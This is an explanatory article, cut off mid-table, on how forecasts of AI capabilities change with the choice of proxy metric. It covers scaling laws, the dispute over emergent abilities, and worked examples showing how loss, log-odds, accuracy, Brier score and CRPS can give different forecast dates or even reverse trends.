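# How much AI capability forecasts depend on the choice of continuous proxy metric

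## Capability forecasts and the scores they extrapolate

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI models will be able to do at a later date, or after training with more computing power. Developers make such forecasts to plan training runs. Governments and safety researchers want them so that they have some warning before a model can do something dangerous.

A forecast that extrapolates a capability score has four parts: the score, a curve, a horizon and a threshold. The score turns a model's behaviour into a number. The forecaster fits the curve to the scores of existing models and extends it to the horizon, which is a date or an amount of compute. The threshold is the score that counts as "capable". In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used the share of problems solved on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software bugs for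 a model to fix, as their score. Their curve had two pieces: a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating, which the website Chatbot Arena computes from users' choices between pairs of answers, and an S-shaped curve from Elo to the share of problems solved. Their horizon was January 2026, about a year ahead, for which they predicted 54% for models in a simple set-up and 87% for models in the best public set-ups. They also estimated when models would reach a threshold of 90%.

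That forecast had usable data, because models in early 2025 already solved a fair share of the problems. Often models solve none, and a curve fitted to their scores is a flat line. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) points out that small models and early training checkpoints can all have indistinguishable accuracies on hard reasoning tasks. Forecasters therefore extrapolate a continuous proxy metric, a score that varies smoothly and stands in for the result of interest, called the target. Any task has many possible smooth scores, and it is far from obvious that they all lead to the same forecast.

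### One sum under several scores

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The common scores all use either these probabilities or the text the model writes.

Take the sum 2417 + 1964 = 4381, and suppose each digit is one token. A model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 to the four correct digits, each given the correct digits before it. For the third digit, it assigns 0.5 to 7, the result of forgetting to carry. If the model always writes the most likely token, it writes 4371.

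Exact match is 1 if the output is identical to the correct answer and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0. Accuracy is the average of such right-or-wrong scores over a set of questions. Token edit distance is the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or substituted to turn the output into the correct answer, which is 1 here.

The remaining scores use the probabilities. Multiplying the four gives 0.173, the model's chance of producing the whole correct answer if it samples its digits according to their probabilities. The answer log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of that number, −1.76. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token, which over these four tokens is 1.76 ÷ 4, or 0.44. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy loss, 1.55, and carries the same information. Forecasters usually compute cross-entropy loss on general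 text rather than on answers. Patel and colleagues, for instance, used 10 million tokens of web pages as a baseline, but a model's loss on web pages need not track its loss on sums.

The same sum can be posed as a multiple-choice question with the options 4381, 4371, 4481 and 3381. Rescaling the model's probabilities so that the four options sum to one might give 0.40, 0.50, 0.07 and 0.03. The choice-normalised probability of the correct answer, 4381, is 0.40. The multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 here. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which here is 0.6² + 0.5² + 0.07² + 0.03², or 0.62. A perfect prediction scores 0 and an even guess among four options scores 0.75.

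Suppose a slightly larger model is identical except at the third digit, where 0.15 of probability has moved from the 7 to the 8.

| Score | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 1 |
| Multiple-choice grade | 0 | 1 |
| Token edit distance (lower is better) | 1 | 0 |
| Answer log-likelihood | −1.76 | −1.44 |
| Cross-entropy loss on the answer (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.36 |
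| Perplexity on the answer (lower is better) | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| Choice-normalised probability | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Exact match has gone from its minimum to its maximum. The answer log-likelihood has risen by about a third of a unit, and nothing in that number marks the point at which the written answer became correct. (Token edit distance also jumps on a single question, since it counts whole tokens. It becomes smooth only as an average over many questions.)

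### Direct and two-stage forecasts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a score to compute, data or model size. For loss a common form is

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that extra compute does not remove, and A and α are constants estimated from smaller models. Cross-entropy loss on general text follows such formulas closely. But few people care about the loss for its own sake, and models with similar loss can have quite different abilities, as Patel and colleagues note.

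A direct forecast fits the target against compute or time, while a two-stage forecast first predicts a proxy from compute and then predicts the target from the proxy. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) includes a two-stage forecast. For each of 17 tasks, the researchers fitted a scaling law from compute to the loss on the correct answer, then an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy, and finally combined the tasks into one overall score. For a larger model left out of every fit, the forecast was 0.3837 and the measured score was 0.3865.

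Other attempts have gone less well. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), the S-shaped second stage fit well, but the first stage drifted once the researchers held out enough of the larger models, and even small errors in the predicted loss greatly changed the accuracy forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that two-stage fits often matched the training data better than direct fits but extrapolated worse. A close fit to existing models is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is good.

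The choice of proxy also matters within the same pipeline. Pimpale and colleagues backtested forecasts by fitting them on earlier models and checking them on later ones. With training compute as the input, the typical error of a direct forecast was 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasting through a single number distilled from many benchmarks reduced the error to 0.105, while forecasting through Elo raised it to 0.197. With release date as the input, forecasting through Elo reduced the error. These figures are noisy and rest on few frontier models, but they are a reason not to treat proxies as interchangeable.

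### The dispute over sudden abilities

Much of the interest in smooth scores comes from a debate over whether capabilities can be forecast at all. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance across many model sizes and then rose steeply. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted such an ability. Loss, by contrast, had followed smooth scaling laws across more than seven orders of magnitude.

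Arithmetic was a prominent case. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training compute). Google's LaMDA models stayed there until about 10²³. Flat scores can be misleading, as they were on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. But scaling up a broadly similar design was enough for Google's PaLM, which later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

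Wei and colleagues warned that exact match on long answers could make steady, compounding improvement look like a jump. They also plotted cross-entropy loss for six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and on all six the loss improved while the headline score was still flat. They did not think this settled whether the choice of score caused the jumps, for three reasons that are still important. The improving loss gave no straightforward way to predict when the jump would come. On the multiple-choice tasks, the losses on right and wrong options fell together and diverged only around the scale at which accuracy rose. On three tasks that required written answers, the jump remained under scores that give partial credit.

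In 2023 three Stanford researchers replied. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the reported jumps came from the researchers' choice of score. Their argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, for example as (N/c)^α with α negative.
2. The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−loss), which also rises smoothly.
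3. If an answer has L tokens and the model must get all of them right, the chance of success is about p^L.
4. The expected token edit distance, by contrast, is about L × (1 − p), which changes in proportion to p.

For a five-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the share of fully correct answers from 3% to 17%, and raising p to 0.9 increases it to 59%. Over the same three values, the edit distance falls in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. For a 20-token answer, the share of fully correct answers rises far more sharply, from about one in a million at p = 0.5 to 12% at p = 0.9 and 82% at p = 0.99. The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but use the assumption because it reproduces the shape of the published curves.

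The curve looks even more sudden when the test is small or there are few large models to plot. A test with 100 questions cannot distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero, so small models appear to have no ability at all. The GPT-3 family available to Schaeffer and colleagues had four sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested whether the choice of score produces sudden jumps in ability by examining GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance instead of accuracy, the jump became a steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L implies if p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens.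 On BIG-Bench, at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores showed any sign of emergence, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the hand-labelled cases. The jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared when the tasks were re-scored with the Brier score. The paper also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Reconstruction improved smoothly across one family of networks, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when only pictures with an error below a fixed cutoff were counted.

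The well-known 92% figure is probably not the best evidence here, because a widely used score will account for many of the claimed jumps simply by being widely used. The experiments that hold the outputs fixed and change only the score are much harder to explain away. Schaeffer and colleagues also answered the partial-credit point by showing that a score can give partial credit and still be far from linear. BLEU and ROUGE, two of the partial-credit scores that Wei and colleagues had used, measure overlap with a reference text, but in simulations both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

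### What the reply left open

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his two colleagues are more careful, saying that some of the emergent abilities reported earlier appear to be products of the analysis but that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists objected that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. In a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, reports several continuous measures changing abruptly together. Such evidence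 often comes from following one model through training, so it bears only indirectly on forecasts from small models to large ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that for many tasks where one score jumps suddenly, another improves smoothly. This does not imply that every smooth score for the task improves in the same way, or that any of them predicts when the target score will move. They suggested that continuous scores are "probably better" for forecasting, but their experiments re-scored existing models and did not predict the performance of new ones. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an ability by a sequence of models, a distribution of questions and a score, so changing the score changes what is being forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and other co-authors found that switching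 from accuracy to the Brier score does not by itself restore predictability.

Two metrics applied to the same models can produce curves of different shapes, as exact match and token edit distance do for GPT-3's arithmetic. They can also give different dates for when models cross a threshold. When a model gets 90% of digits right, only about 59% of its five-digit answers are fully correct, and that share reaches 90% only when the model gets about 98% of digits right. A forecaster who treats 90% digit accuracy as 90% answer accuracy will predict a date that is too early, by an amount that depends on how fast the models are improving.

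One proxy metric can even improve while others worsen. Suppose a new version of the smaller model raises the probability of the correct answer to the earlier sum, 4381, from 0.17 to 0.20, but also raises the probability of the wrong answer 4371 from 0.22 to 0.40. The answer log-likelihood improves from −1.76 to −1.61. If the probabilities of the other two options stay the same, the choice-normalised probability of the correct answer falls from 0.40 to 0.31, and the Brier score worsens from 0.62 to 0.86.

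## How changing the score changes the forecast: the mathematics

Some scores contain the same information in different units. For example, the log-likelihood of the correct answer can be calculated from the probability a model gives to it, and vice versa. This conversion is order-preserving, so the model with the higher probability also has the higher log-likelihood. (Converting to loss reverses the scale, but the ranking of the models stays the same.) Even so, a forecaster who fits a straight line to the probabilities and one who fits a straight line to the log-likelihoods can disagree by decades.

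### One trend in several units

Imagine a family of models in which model k used 10^k times as much training compute as model 0, the smallest. Suppose the loss per token on the correct answer is 10^(−0.2k), so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.63. If the answer has 10 tokens, the probability of producing all of it is exp(−10 × loss).

The table gives the results in four units. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when the chance of success is 50%.

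| k | Loss per token | Log₁₀ of loss | Chance of success | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.0 | 0.005% | −10.00 |
| 1 | 0.631 | −0.2 | 0.18% | −6.31 |
| 2 | 0.398 | −0.4 | 1.9% | −3.96 |
| 3 | 0.251 | −0.6 | 8.1% | −2.43 |

All four columns rank the models in the same order, but the apparent pace of progress depends on the column. The chance of success rises by 0.18 percentage points, then 1.7, then 6.2, which looks like acceleration. The loss falls by 0.37, then 0.23, then 0.15, and the gains in log-odds also shrink, so progress on both measures looks like it is slowing. The logarithm of the loss falls by exactly 0.2 each time.

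A little calculus explains why. Let x be the old score and y = g(x) the new one, where g is a smooth rising function. Then

slope of y = g′(x) × (slope of x)

curvature of y = g′(x) × (curvature of x) + g″(x) × (slope of x)²

Since g′ is positive, a rising trend still rises, although its steepness changes. The curvature gains an extra term from the choice of units, which can be large enough to turn a slowdown into an acceleration. For any steadily rising trend, some g makes it a straight line, and others bend it upwards or downwards.

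### Which questions need which scale

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone plotted language model scores. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without agreeing. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in what changes can be made to the numbers without losing information. Apart from numbers used only as labels, like those on football shirts, he distinguished three kinds of scale.

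| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Example | Questions it can answer about AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any order-preserving change | Hardness of minerals | Which model is better? Has any model overtaken a given one? |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Is progress speeding up? Was the latest gain larger than the one before? |
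| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | By what percentage does ability grow each year? How long does it take to double? |

The date at which models will cross a threshold does not fit neatly into one row. In the example, a loss below 0.0693 and a chance of success above 50% are the same event, so once it has happened, its date is the same in either unit. Predicting the date requires extending a curve, and a straight line in loss is not straight in chance of success, so extending a straight line in each unit can give different dates.

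Loss and probability give more than a ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Stevens later added a category of "absolute" scales, such as probability, that allow no change of units. An 8.1% chance of success is more than four times a 1.9% chance. The difficulty comes when a forecaster treats the number as a measure of something else, such as mathematical ability. *AI Benchmarking Has a Y-Axis Problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard problems. If a new model scores 20 percentage points more than the last one, the total score is consistent with both unusually fast growth in mathematical ability and a single new skill that unlocked 60 similar problems.

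Research on school tests gives some idea of how much the choice of scale matters with real data. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, studied the reading scores of American children. In one of their two surveys, the gap between black and white children grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. By applying order-preserving changes to the scores, they found scales on which the gap did not grow at all and others on which it grew twice as much as on the published scale. Nielsen (2015), in the preliminary paper *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, examined how wrong a test's scale would have to be to reverse a conclusion. Reversing the black-white reading gap at one point in time required an error of at least 2 standard deviations somewhere on the scale. For a change over time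 in the reading gap between richer and poorer students, an error of 0.15 standard deviations was enough. Capability forecasts are also about changes over time, so they resemble the second case, where a smaller error could reverse the conclusion.

Keeping only the rankings would discard useful information. Nielsen points out that a student with 1500 on the SAT, an American university entrance test, is plausibly closer in ability to one with 1510 than to one with 1000, even if the scale is imperfect. Stevens also accepted that researchers often get useful results by averaging scores that are strictly only ordinal. Bond and Lang suggest tying the scale to an outcome that people care about, such as later earnings, or later test results when earnings are not yet available. For a capability forecast, the natural outcome is the target itself, so a scale should be judged by how well it predicts the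 target for models not used in the fit.

### Four forecasts from the same four models

Suppose four forecasters have the results for k = 0 to 3 and want to know when success will reach 50%. Each converts the results to a different score, fits a straight line against k by least squares, and extends the line to the value that corresponds to 50%. That value is −1.159 for the logarithm of the loss, 0.0693 for the loss, 0 for the log-odds and 0.5 for the probability. The example assumes that the loss follows a power law in compute, which makes the logarithm of the loss a straight line against k, so the forecaster who uses that score is bound to be right.

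R² is the share of the variation in the four data points that the line accounts for. To turn compute into time in the table, we assume that k = 3 is today's largest model and that compute grows fivefold each year.

| Straight line in | Fitted line | R² | Predicted k for 50% | Wait | True success at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log₁₀ of loss | −0.2k | 1.00 | 5.80 | 4 years | 50% |
| Loss | 0.942 − 0.248k | 0.96 | 3.52 | 9 months | 14% |
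| Log-odds | −9.43 + 2.51k | 0.96 | 3.76 | 13 months | 17% |
| Probability | −0.014 + 0.026k | 0.78 | 19.75 | 24 years | 99.9% |

The two early forecasts are the most worrying because they look reasonable. A straight line in log-odds is a logistic curve, a standard choice for success rates. Both lines fit with an R² of 0.96, yet they place the crossing at less than a hundredth of the compute actually required. One warning sign is that the line in loss reaches zero, which would mean perfect success, at k = 3.80 and then becomes negative. Another is that the true losses lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, which usually happens when a straight line is fitted to a curve. With noisy data and only four models, this pattern would be easy to miss.

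A backtest would have revealed the problem. The model with k = 3 has a true success rate of 8.1%. When fitted only to k = 0, 1 and 2, the line in loss predicts 47%, the line in log-odds predicts 33%, and the line in probability predicts 2.5%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that loss is a good score and probability a bad one. The correct forecast and the earliest forecast both used the loss, and they differ only in the curve. Conversely, a forecaster who prefers to work with probabilities can get the right answer by fitting

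chance of success = exp(−10 × 10^(a − bk))

which is the power law in loss rewritten for the new unit. The fit gives a = 0 and b = 0.2, and success reaches 50% at k = 5.80, as before. When the forecaster transforms the curve along with the score, the forecast stays the same. The disagreement in the table comes from fitting the same simple curve, a straight line, to every score.

With noisy data, one difference remains, because the choice of score affects how much each error counts. Suppose the model with k = 3 succeeds on 10% of questions rather than 8.1%, which could easily happen by chance on a test with 200 questions. Fitting the power law by least squares in the logarithm of the loss moves the forecast from 5.8 to 5.5, while fitting the equivalent curve by least squares in the probabilities moves it to 5.2. The probability fit moves the forecast further because the smaller models all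 have success rates close to zero and the curve can hardly miss them by much, so the largest models determine the fit almost alone. The gap of 0.3 between the two forecasts amounts to a doubling of compute, but it is small compared with the gap of 16 between the earliest and latest forecasts in the table.

Measurement errors in the largest models strongly affect the forecast, even in logarithms. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that when a scaling law is a straight line in logarithms, its prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights that depend on how far each model lies from the middle of the data and how far the forecast reaches. In the example, the predicted log-loss at k = 5.8 is the sum of −1.04 times the first measurement, −0.18 times the second, 0.68 times the third and 1.54 times the fourth. The fourth measurement comes from the largest model, so an error in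 it grows by about half in the forecast, and would grow more if the forecast reached further. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that uncertainty about the exponent adds more to the forecast's uncertainty as the logarithmic distance from the data increases.

In practice, forecasters do not know the true curve. Power laws have a long record for loss on general text but a much shorter one for loss on the answers to a particular task, so using one there is an assumption that forecasters can test only on held-out models. Capability indices also depend on an assumed curve. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes an S-shaped link between ability and benchmark scores.

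### When one score cannot be converted into another

Every score discussed so far can be calculated from any of the others. Many pairs of scores are not related in this way, so knowing the right curve for one is not enough to determine the right curve for the other.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* traces how multiple-choice accuracy is computed from the log-likelihood of the correct option. The first step, from log-likelihood to probability, preserves order, so for each question the rank correlation between score and compute stays the same. The next step, to the choice-normalised probability, brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. If the correct option out of four has probability 0.4 and the others have 0.2 each, the model is right. If the correct option still has 0.4 but one wrong option has 0.5, the model is wrong.

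The paper argues that such differences do not cancel over a large set of questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them overtakes the correct option or falls behind it, so there is no reason for gains on some questions to offset losses on others. Knowing the average probability of wrong options does not help much either, because accuracy also depends on how that probability is spread within each question.

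Even without wrong options, the average loss on a test does not determine the average success rate. Suppose a test has two questions, and the loss on each is the negative log probability of its whole correct answer. If the losses are 0.1 and 5.9, the model succeeds on the first question 90% of the time and on the second 0.3% of the time, for an average of 45%. If both losses are 3, the average loss is the same, but the model succeeds only 5% of the time on each question. For a given average loss, average success is lowest when all questions are equally hard for the model, and it can be much higher when they are not.

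How much variation in difficulty between questions changes a forecast depends on the success threshold. Take the model family from before, whose loss on a whole answer is 10 × 10^(−0.2k), and two tests with the same average loss for every model. On the first, every question has this loss. On the second, half the questions have one-fifth of it and the other half have nine-fifths. Models reach 30% success at k = 2.9 on the second test but only at k = 4.6 on the first, a fiftyfold difference in compute. They reach 50% at k = 5.1 on the second and 5.8 on the first, and 90% at 9.8 and 9.9. A forecaster who predicted the average loss perfectly would still need to know how difficulty varies between questions, especially for the low thresholds that matter for early warning.

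Averaging can also produce a curve that describes none of the individual questions. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. But researchers had found that average results on sets of problems improve much more slowly, following a power law in n. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this difference using results from a family of small models on 128 mathematics problems. Results on each problem did follow the exponential pattern. The power law came from a small share of very hard problems, which make up more and more of the remaining failures as the number of attempts grows.

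For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average failure rate after n attempts is 1/(n + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. A single problem with p = 0.5 has a failure rate of 0.2% after 9 attempts. In general, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same power law from any spread of difficulty with this shape near zero.

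The practical advice is to keep the results for each question. In tests on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent by first fitting the distribution of p across problems, and their relative error was about a tenth of that from the usual method of fitting a line to the averages. Zhao also recommends separating questions by difficulty. If models get worse on the easy questions while they improve on the hard ones, the total can stay flat and then suddenly rise, but the trend in each group is easier to interpret.

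Zhao also describes a model of learning in which the average loss falls smoothly even though individual skills arrive abruptly. The model acquires separate skills one after another, starting with those that are useful most often, and its loss is roughly the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks. If a few skills are common and a great many are rare, this sum falls smoothly. A skill that matters for one token in a million barely changes the average when the model acquires it, so even an excellent forecast of the average loss can't show when that will happen.

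### Floors, ceilings and guesses

The floor E in a scaling law is the loss that extra compute cannot remove. For general text, it is usually interpreted as the unpredictability of the text itself. The floor matters for the choice of units because a power law describes only the loss above it. Stevens held that logarithms are proper only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. For the loss that extra compute can remove, the true zero is E, which nobody can observe directly.

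In the worked example the floor is zero, but a forecaster might wrongly assume a floor of 0.05 and fit a power law to the loss above it. The fit has an R² of 0.999 in logarithms and comes within 1.5% of every measured loss, so the mistake is very hard to notice. But it moves the forecast for 50% success from k = 5.8 to k = 7.6, which is almost 60 times as much compute. The assumed floor also implies that success can never exceed exp(−0.5), or 61%. With a floor of 0.07 the limit would be just under 50%, and the forecaster would predict that models never reach 50% success.

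Published fits show the same sensitivity. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. The paper adds that a plot of loss against size on logarithmic axes should strictly be curved, although researchers commonly draw a straight line. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) points out that the straight line is a good approximation only far above the floor. Improvement slows as the loss approaches the floor.

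Estimating the floor together with everything else is hard, because errors in the other constants can compensate for a wrong value of E. *Skaling* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing pairs of models. The floor cancels when one loss is subtracted from another, so the researchers could fit the shape of the curve first and estimate the floor afterwards. With a standard scaling law, this reduced the error on distant extrapolations from 2.46% to 0.79% on one dataset and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. Errors this small can matter, because the curve with the mistaken floor of 0.05 in the worked example was within 1.5% of every measured loss.

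Accuracy also has a floor, since models can guess. Suppose the example becomes a multiple-choice test with four options, and a model guesses at random whenever it does not find the answer. Its accuracy is then 0.25 + 0.75s, where s is the chance of finding the answer. Accuracy reaches 50% when s is only a third, at k = 4.8 rather than 5.8. If one wrong option is so implausible that models never choose it, guesses are right a third of the time and accuracy reaches 50% at k = 4.3. A forecaster who reads 50% accuracy as a 50% chance of finding the answer would predict the ability at a tenth to a thirtieth of the compute it requires.

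A ceiling on accuracy has the opposite effect. If a fifth of the answer key is wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 80%. In the version with written answers, observed accuracy then reaches 50% at k = 6.6 instead of 5.8, and never reaches 90%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* allows for both limits with a curve that stays flat at a floor until some level of scale, then rises in an S-shape towards a maximum that may be below 100%.

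Extra constants make a curve more realistic, but the data have to be able to determine them. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) compared a plain power law with a curve that levels off at a ceiling, using simulated growth curves. Over the full 500 steps, the curve with a ceiling fit better, even after a penalty for its extra constants. But when the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 100 steps, the power law predicted the remaining 400 more accurately in all five runs. In one run, its typical error was 23, compared with 504 for the curve with a ceiling. Growth had not yet begun to level off in the first 100 steps, so they contained almost no information about where the ceiling was.

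## Experiments that score the same model outputs in several ways

Nobody knows the true curve for real models, so researchers have to measure how much the choice of metric matters. The cleanest way is to score one set of outputs with several metrics. The models, questions and prompts then stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the metric.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) found that the rankings of 31 language models shifted when multiple-choice tests gave credit for ruling out wrong options or for reaching the answer on a later attempt. But each scoring scheme needed its own prompt, so the models' outputs also differed between schemes.

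### From log-likelihood to accuracy

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, scored the same outputs in several ways for five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers used eight sizes of Pythia model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each. They also used seven sizes of Cerebras-GPT, up to 13 billion parameters, and checkpoints of models with 1 or 7 billion parameters from the other three families. They estimated the training compute for each checkpoint as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

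They then scored every question at each step of the calculation that leads from log-likelihood to accuracy, where q is the choice-normalised probability:

log p(correct) → p(correct) → q(correct) = p(correct) ÷ [p(option 1) + … + p(option n)] → Brier score or accuracy

At each step, the paper calculated the correlation between score and compute across the models in a family for each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood. After normalising, only about 40% did. Using the Brier score left this share almost unchanged, and using accuracy lowered the correlations further.

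The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The researchers summarised each set of correlations in four ways, including the mean and the median, and checked how often the scores came in the expected order, with log-likelihood highest and accuracy lowest. Across benchmarks, model families and summaries, the order held in at least 82.4% of cases with Pearson's correlation, 85.6% with Spearman's and 90.4% with Kendall's. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations compare only the ranking of the models, so changing the units of a score doesn't affect them. Normalising therefore does more than change the scale, and a forecaster can't reverse its effect by fitting a different curve to the same scores.

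The cause is the wrong options. Suppose four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, assign these probabilities to the options of one question. (They are small because a model could write many things that are not on the list.)

| Relative compute | Correct option | Wrong option A | Wrong options B and C, each | Choice-normalised probability | Brier score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
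| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.34 | Right |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.71 | Wrong |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.24 | Right |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.63 | Wrong |

The probability of the correct option doubles from each model to the next, so the rank correlation between log-likelihood and compute is 1. For the choice-normalised probability, the correlation is 0 because the probability of option A rises and falls. The Brier score ranks the four models in the same order as the choice-normalised probability, so its correlation is also 0. It uses only the normalised probabilities and can't recover the information that normalising removed. The correlation for accuracy is −0.45.

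A forecaster could also try to predict the probabilities of the wrong options. The probabilities of correct and wrong options tended to rise together with compute, which suggests that scaling laws for individual wrong options might exist. But when the correct option's probability was the same, the probability on the wrong options still varied by several orders of magnitude. Accuracy depends on much smaller differences. In the table, the largest model would have been right if option A had received 0.07 instead of 0.10. The researchers left open whether anyone can fit and extrapolate such trends for every option of every question.

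It is unclear how far these results carry over to current models. The models tested were small and mostly date from 2023. In two of the five families, all the checkpoints were the same size, so "more compute" meant only longer training. Today's models also usually write out their reasoning before they choose an option, and the probabilities of the options then depend on what they wrote. The correlations are also for single questions, and totals over a benchmark are usually steadier.

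A high correlation with compute does not by itself make a metric a good proxy. Log-likelihood follows compute closely partly because it ignores the wrong options, which is also why it does not determine accuracy.

### A trend that changes direction

Normalising weakened a trend in the previous experiment, but in another, the choice between two respectable scores reversed the trend. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested language models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6 as forecasters. They ran games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, between AI players and froze each game partway through. The language models read a report on the state of the game and predicted each player's treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies and overall score at seven later times.

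For each quantity, a model gave five values, which it expected the outcome to fall below with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The researchers joined these into a full probability distribution and scored it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared term is a Brier score for the yes-or-no question "will the outcome be at most z?" (Merrill and colleagues count the squared error for only one of the two answers, which is half the sum over both.) The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every threshold z, and lower is better. If a forecast puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS is the distance between that value and the outcome.

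The researchers measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

| Quantities | Forecast horizon | Score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Shortest | CRPS | +0.67 |
| All six | Longest | CRPS | −0.42 |
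| The four that often fall | All seven | CRPS | −0.51 |
| The four that often fall | All seven | Brier score | +0.50 |

The last two rows give the fair comparison because they use the same forecasts from the same 28 models. The researchers used each model's distribution to find the probability that the quantity would exceed its median across 55 game worlds, then calculated the Brier score of that probability. The correlation between Brier score and capability was +0.45 on a separate set of yes-or-no questions, but the models' outputs there were different. The figure of −0.42 covers all six quantities at the longest horizon only, so comparing it directly with +0.50 would mix a change of questions and horizons with the change of score.

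### How the tail causes the reversal

A forecast can be better than another on the Brier score but worse on the CRPS. For example, suppose two models forecast a quantity, and the yes-or-no question is whether it will exceed 100.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% on 80, 50% on 120 | 20% on 80, 60% on 120, 20% on 1,000 |
| Probability of exceeding 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Brier score if the outcome is 120 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
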